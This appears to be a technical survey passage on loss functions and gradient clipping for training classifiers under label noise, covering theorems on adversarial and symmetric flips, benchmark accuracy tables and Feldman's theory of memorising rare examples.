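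*Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) showed that gradient clipping does not protect against label noise in general. For a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to replacing the loss with one that follows the original curve until its slope reaches a limit and then continues as a straight line. The update grows with the error up to that limit and then stays constant. The new loss is still convex, and the paper used Long and Servedio's construction to show that, for some separable dataset, a classifier trained with this loss under symmetric label flips does no better than random guessing.

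Clipping at a threshold of 0.05 fixes the classifier on the four points for some values of γ but not others. With γ = 0.01, it reduces the backward push of the flipped large-margin copies from 0.1 to at most 0.005. The other three points can push the first weight forward by about 0.01, which is more, so the classifier gets every point right. With γ = 0.001, their push is ten times weaker, and the classifier gets the penalisers wrong again.

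The variant that Menon and colleagues propose is the remedy described earlier, which caps only the slope of −log p, where p is the probability of the supplied label. With a cap τ above 1, the push on the logit is

U(e) = e when e ≤ 1 − 1/τ

U(e) = τ e(1 − e) when e > 1 − 1/τ

This rule is redescending, so it is not monotone. With τ = 10 it follows cross-entropy up to e = 0.9, then falls to 0.48 at e = 0.95 and to zero at e = 1. It still meets the condition for avoiding lock-in on a repeated input.

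In the four-point example with τ = 10, the average backward push of the large-margin point never exceeds 0.0025. With γ = 0.01, training from zero overcomes this push and ends at (220, 0). With γ = 0.001, the other points push forward by only about 0.001, so training from zero stalls in a local minimum with the penalisers on the wrong side, although (2,200, 0) is a much better solution. Dependence on the starting point is also a problem for redescending estimators in statistics.

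For the variant, Menon and colleagues proved only that the best classifier for the clean labels has a loss on the noisy labels within some constant of the lowest possible. This limits how far flips can distort the loss, but does not guarantee a particular accuracy.

They also trained deep networks, which the theorems do not cover, on images with symmetric label flips. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

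| Dataset and rule | No flips | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 92.4 | 72.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary clipping | 88.3 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| CIFAR-10, variant with τ = 2 | 91.6 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 66.6 | 49.7 | 29.9 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary clipping | 28.8 | 20.6 | 14.7 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, variant with τ = 10 | 66.2 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 18.5 |

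Ordinary clipping at this threshold (0.1) mostly did worse than no clipping. The variant did far better on noisy labels and lost less than one point on clean ones. Menon and colleagues caution that real data are often easier than the worst case, and that with several examples per step, clipping is no longer equivalent to a simple change of loss function.

### Flips chosen by an adversary

Symmetric flips are the mildest kind of noise. In the harshest kind, an adversary chooses which labels to flip. The question is then how close training can come to opt, the error rate of the best linear classifier on the corrupted labels.

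Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, proved that minimizing a convex loss of the margin cannot guarantee an error within a constant factor of opt, even when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Here opt is the lowest error of any halfspace. The adversary only has to flip the labels of most points far from the origin, and the same flips work against every convex loss. In this respect the result is stronger than Long and Servedio's, which needs a dataset fitted to the loss.

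The size of the effect depends on leverage, because the flipped points' pull on the weights is roughly their share of the data, opt, times their distance from the origin. When extreme inputs are more common, the most distant points lie farther out. The table gives lower bounds on the error for a convex loss, up to unknown constants.

| Inputs | Order of the error | opt = 1% | opt = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
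| Normal | opt × √log(1/opt) | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Log-concave (tails may be exponential) | opt × log(1/opt) | 4.6% | 0.09% |
| Heavy-tailed, with s = 3 | opt^(1 − 1/s) | 4.6% | 0.22% |

For normal inputs the penalty is mild. It grows without limit relative to opt, but very slowly.

The non-convex alternative is the loss 1/(1 + exp(m/σ)), with the weight vector held at length one. This is the absolute error e of a classifier whose confidence the user fixes through the width σ, so its gradient is proportional to e(1 − e) and fades for points far from the boundary on either side. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient training on this loss reaches an error proportional to opt, plus an arbitrarily small ε. Every stationary point is close to the best direction or its exact opposite, and counting mistakes on fresh examples distinguishes the two.

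If the width σ is too small, only points very near the boundary count, and the adversary may have flipped the labels of all of them. For normal inputs, the proof needs σ to be more than 30,000 times opt. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks as the noise vanishes, but gives no useful guarantee at a noise rate of 1%.

Logistic regression can do much worse than these lower bounds. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) constructs a distribution that meets the same regularity conditions but on which logistic regression's error is of order √opt, which is 10% when opt is 1%. The paper also shows that one further convex step with the hinge loss reduces the error to opt times logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which concerns minimising a single convex loss and does not rule out such factors.

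*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) takes the idea of several convex steps further, for noise in which each input has its own flip probability, up to a limit below one half. Dividing a suitable convex loss by each example's distance from the boundary would turn it into a count of mistakes, but the result would not be convex. The algorithm instead computes the distances from a vector that is held fixed during each step, so each step is convex and the sequence of steps approximates minimizing the count. The amount of data it needs is close to the minimum that theorists think is possible for an efficient method.

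Other limits apply to every update function, monotone or redescending. According to *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026), the standard evidence that these problems are computationally hard covers every algorithm that uses the data only through averages, which includes gradient training. For adversarial flips, the known lower bounds of this kind imply that the time needed to reach opt + ε, rather than a multiple of opt, grows exponentially as ε shrinks.

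### What each theorem assumes

| Theorem | Model | Inputs | Wrong labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Servedio, 2010 | Linear, no constant term | Four points, chosen after the loss and flip rate | Symmetric, any rate below one half | Every convex potential gets half wrong |
| van Rooyen and colleagues | Any, with bounded scores | Any | Symmetric, any rate below one half | The unhinged loss gives the same error rate as without flips |
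| Long and Servedio, 2021 | Linear, bounded weights | Three separable points | None | The unhinged loss gets half wrong |
| Mansour and colleagues | Trees, nearest neighbours and similar | All possible inputs present in training | Symmetric, any rate below one half | Convex losses reach the best prediction |
| Menon and colleagues | Linear | Separable, chosen to suit the loss | Symmetric | Clipped cross-entropy can be no better than guessing |
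| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Linear, no constant term | Spread smoothly around the origin | Any, up to a share opt | The sigmoid loss stays proportional to opt, and no convex loss does |

Most of these results describe the minimum of the average loss over unlimited data, so they leave out errors from having few examples. The negative results for symmetric flips show only that a bad dataset exists, and the four-point dataset is bad because one input lies far from the rest. None of the theorems covers deep networks, whose internal representations of the inputs, and therefore the inputs' leverage, change during training.

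## Loss functions that shrink the update on large errors

Wang and colleagues want mislabelled examples to get smaller updates. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Throughout training, the network gave the flipped labels much lower probabilities than the unflipped ones. A rule that shrinks the update on large errors would therefore mostly shrink the updates from wrong labels.

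Wang and colleagues set the size of the gradient directly, as exp(β pᵏ(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the supplied label. The expression peaks at p = k/(k + 1), so k determines which examples count most. With k = 1 and β = 8, an example at p = 0.5 counts 7.4 times as much as one at p = 0 or p = 1. The rule is monotone when k = 0 and β is above zero. Wang and colleagues tune the position of the peak for each dataset.

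### Symmetric losses

*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) gives an older argument for the same kind of rule, based on the values of the loss. It defines a loss as symmetric if, for every prediction, its values over all K possible labels sum to the same constant C. The main theorem concerns symmetric noise at rate η.

Let L be the loss on an input's true label. The true label appears with probability 1 − η, and each of the K − 1 wrong labels appears with probability η/(K − 1). The losses on the wrong labels add up to C − L, so the average loss under noise is

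(1 − η)L + [η/(K − 1)](C − L) = constant + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]L

The factor in front of L is positive when η is below (K − 1)/K. Noise then shrinks and shifts every classifier's average loss in the same way, so the classifier with the lowest average loss on clean labels also has the lowest average loss on noisy labels.

Absolute error, 1 − p, is symmetric because the K class probabilities sum to one, so the losses over all K possible labels sum to K − 1. With ten classes and 40% of labels flipped evenly to the other nine, a classifier with clean loss L has an expected loss of 0.4 + 0.56L on the noisy labels. A classifier with a clean loss of 0.1 gets 0.46 and one with a clean loss of 0.2 gets 0.51, so their order is unchanged.

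Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum over all possible labels depends on the prediction. With ten classes, the sum is 23.0 if all the probabilities are equal, and 41.5 if one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each. Label noise therefore raises the loss more for confident predictions. A classifier that gives the true class 0.91 has a clean loss of 0.09, compared with 0.51 for one that gives it 0.6, if each divides the rest equally. With 40% noise, the average losses are 1.90 and 1.55, so the less confident classifier has the lower loss. Both still rank the true class first, so the reversal does no harm for a single input. It can do harm when the model must trade off one input against another, as in Long and Servedio's four-point example.

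Ghosh and colleagues also prove weaker results for two other kinds of noise:

- If the noise rate varies between inputs but the wrong classes remain equally likely, a loss of zero on clean labels is enough to guarantee that the best classifier is unchanged. If that loss is ρ instead, training on noisy labels can raise it to as much as ρ/[1 − Kη/(K − 1)], where η is now the highest noise rate of any input. With ten classes and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 0.15 for a highest rate of 60% and 0.45 for 80%.
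- If the noise depends on the class, the guarantee again assumes a clean loss of zero. It also assumes that no single loss value exceeds C/(K − 1) and that each class's right label is more common than any one wrong label.

Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-loss condition restrictive, but found that symmetric losses did well in experiments that did not meet it. None of the theorems applies to noise where both the rate and the direction of the mistakes depend on the input.

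The theorems also compare classifiers on unlimited data. In a finite training set where each picture has one label, a network that memorises every label has an absolute error of zero, the lowest possible, so symmetry does not protect against memorisation.

Wang and colleagues reject symmetry as a criterion because it concerns the value of the loss, not the size of the update. In their experiments, cross-entropy, the least robust loss according to the theory, was very competitive with absolute error, squared error and generalised cross-entropy.

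### Why absolute error fails with many classes

An untrained network with K classes gives each class a probability of about 1/K, so every error e is about 1 − 1/K. The cross-entropy update is then nearly at full strength, while the absolute error update is e(1 − e), or about 1/K.

| Classes | Error at the start | Cross-entropy push | Absolute-error push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
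| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem. With 100 classes, a rate 100 times as high would restore the initial push, but an example whose error then fell to 0.5 would push with a strength of 25, compared with a maximum of 1 under cross-entropy.

In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang (2023) compared absolute error with cross-entropy on clean labels, after rescaling each loss so that its largest possible update was 1. On CIFAR-10, absolute error reached 91.9% test accuracy and cross-entropy 93.0%. On CIFAR-100, absolute error reached 9.9% and cross-entropy 71.0%. The network trained with absolute error underfitted, classifying only 10.3% of its training images correctly. On WebVision, a set of images from web searches, absolute error reached 0.50% accuracy with 200 classes and 0.25% with 400,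 the same as random guessing.

### One scale for all the losses

Ou and Zhang put the losses on a common scale. For each example they define a soft margin Δ, the logit of the supplied label minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. The soft margin is never larger than the ordinary margin, and it determines the probability of the label:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ))

The gradient of any loss that depends only on p is a weight times the gradient of Δ. The gradient of Δ is the same for every loss, so these losses differ only in the weight, which is the update function U(e) written in terms of Δ instead of e. Ou and Zhang call this a curriculum view because the weights determine which examples the network learns from at each stage of training.

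The number of classes determines where the examples start on this scale. If a new network's logits are random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average margin is about −2.6 for ten classes, −5.1 for a hundred and −7.4 for a thousand. Absolute error's weight is a bell-shaped curve centred on Δ = 0, so with more classes the examples start further out on its left tail.

The same scale explains why redescending losses resist wrong labels. Correctly labelled pictures share patterns, so their margins rise first, which moves them towards the peak of the bell and gives them more weight. The margins of mislabelled pictures fall, so they lose weight. In the mildest of three settings with random flips on CIFAR-10, the average mislabelled example had 2.6 times the weight of a correctly labelled one under cross-entropy, but only 0.28 times under absolute error. Compared with training on clean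 labels, accuracy fell by 15.5 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 with absolute error. With labels from crowd workers, the relative weight was 1.9 under cross-entropy and 0.76 under absolute error, and accuracy fell by 28.5 and 10.4 points. Absolute error therefore separates real mistakes from correct labels less well than it separates random flips.

### Keeping some push on large errors

Most of the remedies are compromises between cross-entropy and absolute error. The table gives each loss's push at the start of training as a percentage of that loss's own largest push. The last column shows the test accuracy that Ou and Zhang measured on CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

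| Loss | U(e), with p = 1 − e | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | e | 90 | 99 | 100 | 71.0 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, a = 0.7 | e(1 − ae) | 93 | 85 | 84 | 71.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.3 | e(1 − e)^q | 91 | 50 | 25 | 70.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | e(1 − e)^q | 57 | 12 | 3 | – |
| Asymmetric unhinged, a = 1.1, q = 5 | e(1 − e)(a − p)^(q−1) | 85 | 13 | 1.4 | 59.6 |
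| Asymmetric generalised cross-entropy, a = q = 0.1 | e(1 − e)(a + p)^(q−1) | 79 | 15 | 1.6 | 51.3 |
| Absolute error | e(1 − e) | 36 | 4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |

Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, has the loss (1 − p^q)/q. It approaches cross-entropy as q goes to 0 and equals absolute error at q = 1. The update is largest when the error e = 1 − p is 1/(1 + q), so the peak moves from e = 1 to e = 0.5 as q rises from 0 to 1. The recommended q of 0.7 puts the peak at 0.59. That setting works for ten classes but makes the updates small for a thousand.

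Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted average of cross-entropy and absolute error, with weight a on absolute error. Despite its name, it is not a symmetric loss, because cross-entropy is not symmetric. If a is at most one half, its push rises all the way to e = 1, so it meets the monotone condition. Even at a = 0.7, the push falls only from a peak of 0.36 to 0.30 at e = 1. It learns as easily as cross-entropy and resists wrong labels only a little better when there are many classes.

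Normalised losses divide the loss on the supplied label by the sum of the losses on all labels. The normalised losses for all labels then add up to one, which makes any positive loss symmetric. However, the divisor grows as the network becomes confident. For cross-entropy with 100 classes, it is about 460 when all the probabilities are equal and about 1,370 when 99 classes have a probability of one in a million each. The update is therefore largest at the start and shrinks faster than under cross-entropy. In Ou and Zhang's test on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, normalised cross-entropy reached 29.7% accuracy.

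Active-passive losses add a normalised loss to absolute error. Both parts are symmetric, so the sum is too. Ma and colleagues, who introduced these losses in 2020, argued that an "active" loss raises the probability of the supplied label, while a "passive" one also lowers the others. Ou and Zhang object that the same formula can be active or passive depending on how it is written. They attribute the benefit to timing, with the normalised part producing its largest updates at the start and absolute error taking over once the examples have moved towards the centre. The combined loss reached 68.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, far above either part alone.

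Asymmetric losses, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2021, relax the symmetry condition. When the labels for one input disagree, the loss must be lowest when the network gives the most common label a probability of 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities match each label's share. For a loss that depends only on p, this holds if the steepest slope divided by the shallowest is smaller than the ratio of right labels to copies of the most common wrong label. Absolute error has the same slope everywhere, so its slope ratio is 1 and the right label only has to be more common than any wrong one. For cross-entropy, the slope ratio is infinite.

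Settings that give a stronger guarantee can make the model learn poorly. The asymmetric unhinged loss with a = 3 and q = 0.7 has a slope ratio of 1.13, so the guarantee holds when the right label is more than 1.13 times as common as the most common wrong one. That loss reached only 8.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100. With a = 1.1 and q = 5 it reached 59.6%, but the slope ratio rises to 11⁴, or 14,641. With 100 classes and 40% random flips, the right label is only about 150 times as common as any one wrong label, so the guarantee doesn't hold for the second pair of settings.

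The bi-tempered loss (Amid and colleagues, 2019) replaces the logarithm in cross-entropy and the exponential in softmax with adjustable versions. Its update has no simple formula, but it shrinks slowly as the error grows, so examples with very large errors still affect training. This lets it learn a thousand classes without changes, which few robust losses can do, but also makes it less robust. In tests by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (*Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*), it reached 68.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% random labels, compared with 65.7% for cross-entropy and 86.8% for generalised cross-entropy.

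### Moving the examples instead of the curve

Staats and colleagues kept the shape of absolute error but raised the probability that the supplied label has at the start of training. During training, they add a fixed number ε to that label's logit before applying softmax. They choose ε so that the label's starting probability averages 0.15, which makes the initial update about half the largest that absolute error can produce, regardless of the number of classes. The required ε is 0.5 for ten classes, 3.0 for a hundred and 5.2 for a thousand.

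On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, the shift raised the accuracy of training with absolute error from 6.8% to 76.5%, slightly above the 75.9% reached with cross-entropy. With 40% random labels, the shifted loss reached 44.2%, compared with 46.5% for cross-entropy. A smaller shift of 1.5 gave 74.8% on clean labels and 55.7% on noisy ones. The size of the shift thus trades robustness against speed of learning, as q does in generalised cross-entropy. Staats and colleagues think their formula tends to give too large a shift.

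The method of Staats and colleagues makes a network less confident on new pictures. Suppose a network with a thousand classes has learned to give a label a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, with the shift of 5.2 in place. Nobody can apply the shift to a new picture, because its label is unknown. Without the shift, the odds fall by a factor of 181 and the probability drops below 0.05, though the right class may still rank first. Staats and colleagues reduce the problem by shrinking ε during training.

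Ou and Zhang had tried the same shift in 2023 and compared it with stretching the weight curve horizontally, which also puts a typical starting example near the centre. Stretching worked better. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random flips, accuracy with the absolute-error loss rose from 1.3% to 50.0% with the shift and to 60.6% with the stretch, while cross-entropy reached 39.9%. On WebVision with 400 classes, accuracy was 47.3% with the shift, 71.9% with the stretch and 70.2% with cross-entropy. The shift probably did worse because its curve falls off soon after examples begin to improve, so correctly labelled examples stop contributing too early.

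### Ignoring or reversing large errors

Pellegrino and colleagues tested two losses that do more than shrink the update. One of them, piecewise-zero loss, is cross-entropy with a cutoff c, where an example gives no update if the model assigns its label a probability of c or less. This hard cutoff can lock in a wrong belief.

Blurry loss multiplies cross-entropy by a power of the probability, giving −p^γ log p. Its update function is

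U(e) = e p^γ (1 + γ log p)

The last factor is negative when p is below exp(−1/γ), and the example then pushes the network away from its own label. With γ = 0.5, the sign changes at p = 0.135. At p = 0.01, the push is −0.13, compared with +0.99 for cross-entropy. This violates both the sign condition of Keren and colleagues and the monotone condition.

Either rule can fail early in training, when the network gives every label a low probability. With ten classes and γ = 0.5, Blurry loss would push an untrained network away from every label, right or wrong. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore propose starting with cross-entropy, which they used for one pass through the data before switching to Piecewise-zero loss. For CIFAR, they also began with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Even so, in the first passes with Blurry loss on CIFAR-100, most of the correctly labelled examples pushed the network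 away from their labels before it recovered.

Unlike the other studies in this section, Pellegrino and colleagues used the trained networks to find wrong labels. They scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels flipped, cross-entropy scored 0.712, generalised cross-entropy 0.800, Blurry loss 0.800 and Piecewise-zero loss 0.801. The comparison favoured the two new losses, Blurry and Piecewise-zero, because the team chose the best γ and c for each dataset and noise rate but left the rival losses at their recommended settings. With a second method of finding errors, Piecewise-zero loss beat cross-entropy at 10% and 20% flips but did worse at 30% and 40%.

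### Accuracy under label noise

Two papers from 2026 compare many of these losses on the same networks and at the same noise rates, and each also proposes new losses. They are *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) and *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026).

Lemire Paquin and colleagues, and Hu and Ma, both make a loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all labels. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives a version of the unhinged loss for many classes. Lemire Paquin and colleagues mix this loss with absolute error multiplied by K and call the result α-MAE. At the start of training, both parts give the supplied label's logit a gradient of size 1 − 1/K, so the mixture starts learning without trouble however many classes there are. The unhinged part has no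 lower bound, so they rescale the logits to a fixed length. Hu and Ma combine a loss of this type with one that compares the supplied label with each other class in turn. The tables use their "balanced quadratic" loss.

Each cell in the tables gives two test accuracies in per cent, the first from Hu and Ma and the second from Lemire Paquin and colleagues. In the last column, crowd workers labelled the data (CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N), and about 40% of the labels are wrong.

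**CIFAR-10**

| Loss | Clean labels | 40% random flips | 40% class-dependent flips | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 / 93.5 | 58.1 / 69.7 | 73.6 / 75.4 | 61.8 / – |
| Absolute error | – / 88.8 | – / 84.3 | – / 58.7 | – / – |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.3 / 93.5 | 82.3 / 74.3 | 72.8 / 75.3 | 75.3 / – |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 91.3 / 93.0 | 79.4 / 87.9 | 74.0 / 76.3 | 73.7 / – |
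| Normalised cross-entropy + absolute error | 91.0 / 90.9 | 85.9 / 86.0 | 78.0 / 77.8 | 79.8 / 79.7 |
| Normalised + asymmetric generalised cross-entropy | 90.9 / 91.1 | 86.1 / 86.2 | 78.7 / 78.6 | 80.0 / 79.9 |
| Balanced quadratic | 91.6 / – | 87.6 / – | 81.1 / – | 81.8 / – |
| α-MAE | – / 92.6 | – / 88.2 | – / 77.0 | – / 81.3 |

**CIFAR-100**

| Loss | Clean labels | 40% random flips | 40% class-dependent flips | Crowd labels |
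|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.4 / 77.3 | 40.0 / 47.8 | 41.8 / 45.5 | 49.7 / – |
| Absolute error | – / 16.7 | – / 7.3 | – / 5.6 | – / – |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 64.6 / 61.4 | 57.5 / 56.4 | 41.9 / 40.2 | 51.6 / – |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 70.6 / 76.4 | 38.8 / 48.4 | 41.6 / 44.9 | 48.5 / – |
| Normalised cross-entropy + absolute error | 68.0 / 68.2 | 58.1 / 58.0 | 42.1 / 42.5 | 55.1 / 54.3 |
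| Normalised + asymmetric generalised cross-entropy | 69.0 / 68.6 | 59.5 / 59.7 | 44.4 / 44.9 | 55.7 / 56.0 |
| Balanced quadratic | 71.5 / – | 64.6 / – | 60.3 / – | 59.8 / – |
| α-MAE | – / 74.0 | – / 65.9 | – / 42.0 | – / 59.4 |

When labels are flipped at random, the best redescending losses beat cross-entropy by roughly 20 to 30 points. On crowd labels they beat it by about 20 points for CIFAR-10 and 10 for CIFAR-100. The advantage is much less reliable with class-dependent flips, where 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class are moved to one similar class, so the right label is only one and a half times as common as the wrong one. No loss in the tests by Lemire Paquin and colleagues beat cross-entropy under these flips, but Hu and Ma's own loss beat it by almost 19 points.

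The two papers also report different results for older losses. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random flips, their results differ by almost 12 points for cross-entropy and by 8 points in the other direction for generalised cross-entropy. As a result, generalised cross-entropy leads cross-entropy by 24 points in one paper and 5 in the other. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss. Much of a loss's apparent gain can therefore depend on the settings used for the losses it is compared with.

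WebVision is a harder test because its label errors occur naturally. The common benchmark uses 50 of its thousand classes. Staats and colleagues used all thousand, testing the losses first at their originally published settings and then with either a shrinking logit shift or parameters recalculated for the number of classes.

| Loss | 50 classes, Hu and Ma | 50 classes, Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 1,000 classes, published settings | 1,000 classes, adjusted |
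|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.5 | 61.2 | 62.6 | – |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 69.9 | 59.4 | 13.3 | 64.9 |
| Normalised cross-entropy + absolute error | 69.2 | 64.9 | – | – |
| Normalised focal loss + absolute error | – | – | 1.0 | 62.3 |
| Normalised + asymmetric generalised cross-entropy | 67.7 | 63.9 | 7.5 | 63.9 |
| Bi-tempered | – | – | 63.6 | – |
| Absolute error with logit shift | – | – | – | 62.7 |

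For generalised cross-entropy, the adjustment lowered q from 0.7 to 0.48. With a thousand classes, this gives a starting push of 0.036, close to the 0.039 that q = 0.7 gives with a hundred. All the adjusted losses learned, but the best beat cross-entropy by only 2.3 points. The gains were larger on 50 classes, where Hu and Ma's best loss reached 72.2% and a symmetrised form of generalised cross-entropy by Lemire Paquin and colleagues reached 74.0%. On the shopping-website pictures of Clothing1M, Hu and Ma report 68.0% for cross-entropy and 70.0% for their best loss. These losses therefore do improve on cross-entropy when labels are naturally collected, but mostly by a fraction of what they gain when labels are randomly flipped.

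### Early gains and later decline

Shrinking the update on large errors delays the memorisation of wrong labels but does not prevent it. Hu and Ma (July 2026) tracked two leading losses, generalised cross-entropy and a combination of normalised cross-entropy with the asymmetric unhinged loss, on CIFAR-100 under five kinds of noise. Accuracy rose quickly with both losses, then levelled off or fell in several settings, which Hu and Ma take as a sign that the networks had begun to fit the wrong labels. Under 40% class-dependent flips, the combined loss ended at 38.8% accuracy, below cross-entropy's 41.8%.

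The cause is the same as in the model of 100 chicken pictures: once the network has learned the correctly labelled examples, they contribute little to the update, so little opposes the mislabelled ones. Ou and Zhang showed this on MNIST, where a network trained with absolute error at a constant learning rate eventually fitted the wrong labels, despite Ghosh and colleagues' theorem. They could also make cross-entropy look robust by raising or lowering the learning rate.

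The learning-rate schedule can matter more than the loss function. The tables above come from runs in which the rate falls smoothly to zero. Lemire Paquin and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 tests with a rate held constant for the first 95% of training, then cut tenfold. Under 40% class-dependent flips, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 65.0% with α-MAE and from 42.6% to 64.8% with the unhinged loss, overtaking cross-entropy, which rose only from 45.5% to 49.1%.

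The loss can also change during training. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise*, found that no fixed q suited generalised cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with 40% input-dependent noise. With q at 0.7 or below, accuracy rose quickly and then fell markedly. With a higher q, it rose steadily but stayed low. They therefore raise q linearly, typically from about 0.6 to 1.5. Over the run, the push at e = 0.99 drops from 0.062 to 0.001 and the peak push moves from e = 0.63 to e = 0.4, so by the end the network learns mainly from examples it already gets right. Because the loss can underfit at the final q when many labels are wrong, they also add a term that lets the network's predictions differ from some of the supplied labels. Varying the starting q between 0.55 and 0.65 changed accuracy by only about one point, whereas generalised cross-entropy with a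 fixed q was very sensitive to the value chosen.

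## Telling wrong labels from rare correct ones

Keren and colleagues called the monotone rule reasonable if nobody can identify the wrong labels. Losses that shrink large updates rely on a large error being a good enough sign of a wrong label. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the example. If the training set contains many similar pictures, comparing their labels shows which one is out of place. A picture that resembles no other allows no such comparison, and Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner should usually fit its label even though the label may be wrong.

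### Pictures that appear only once

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species from different angles and in different settings. A few subgroups are common, and a long tail of rare ones makes up much of the data. The learner is not given the frequency of any subgroup, and often cannot predict a subgroup's label until it has trained on an example from it.

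Suppose there are two classes and 1,000 training pictures. As in one of Feldman's examples, half of all pictures come from uncommon subgroups and half from extremely rare ones. A coin toss decides each subgroup's class, so knowing one subgroup's label doesn't help predict another's.

| | Uncommon subgroups | Freak subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 500,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
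| Subgroups with exactly one training picture | 184 | 500 |
| Share of future pictures from those subgroups | 18.4% | 0.05% |

The training set contains exactly one picture from each of 684 subgroups. Fitting the 184 uncommon subgroups helps with 18.4% of future pictures, while fitting the 500 extremely rare ones helps with almost none. With only one picture of each, the learner can't tell the two kinds apart. If it ignored all 684 labels and guessed, its error rate would be about 9.2 percentage points higher.

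Now suppose that 20% of the labels are wrong, including about 137 of the 684. If the learner fits all 684, it is wrong on 20% of future pictures from these subgroups, compared with 50% if it guesses. This lowers its overall error by about 5.5 points, even though it memorises 137 wrong labels. Leaving those out would be better still, but the learner cannot tell which they are.

Feldman's theorem gives the general form. For each example that appears once, predicting something other than its label raises the expected error by at least

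τ₁ × (probability that the label is right − probability that the likeliest alternative is right)

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has exactly one member in the training set, about 0.027% in this example. The term in brackets is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If some other label is more likely to be right, the theorem gives no reason to fit the supplied one.

The accuracy a learner loses by not fitting examples that appear only once depends on how common the subgroups are. Feldman calculates this loss for a Zipf distribution, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples appear once. A learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of 15%. If every subgroup is either common or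 extremely rare, the loss is negligible, because a picture that appears once then almost certainly comes from an extremely rare subgroup. If a mislabelled picture has many similar pictures in the training set, the learner can infer the right label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

The theorem is about what the learner has fitted by the end of training, so it is a stronger objection to hard cut-offs and early stopping than to losses such as generalised cross-entropy, which only delay the fitting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, adds that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets, and that memorising wrong labels can lower accuracy when the noise rate is high.

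### What memorised examples contribute

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real networks. Their memorisation score for a picture is the probability that a network trained with it gives it its supplied label, minus the same probability for networks trained without it. Because leaving out one picture at a time would have taken millions of training runs, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on each of MNIST and CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the data. They then compared the networks that had seen a given picture with those that had not.

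About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures scored 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6. The highest-scoring pictures were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. The correctly labelled ones evidently improved accuracy more than the mislabelled ones reduced it.

The theory also predicts that memorising a picture improves accuracy on a few specific test pictures. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised accuracy on the test picture by at least 15 percentage points.

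| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test pictures affected | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Affected by only one training picture | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

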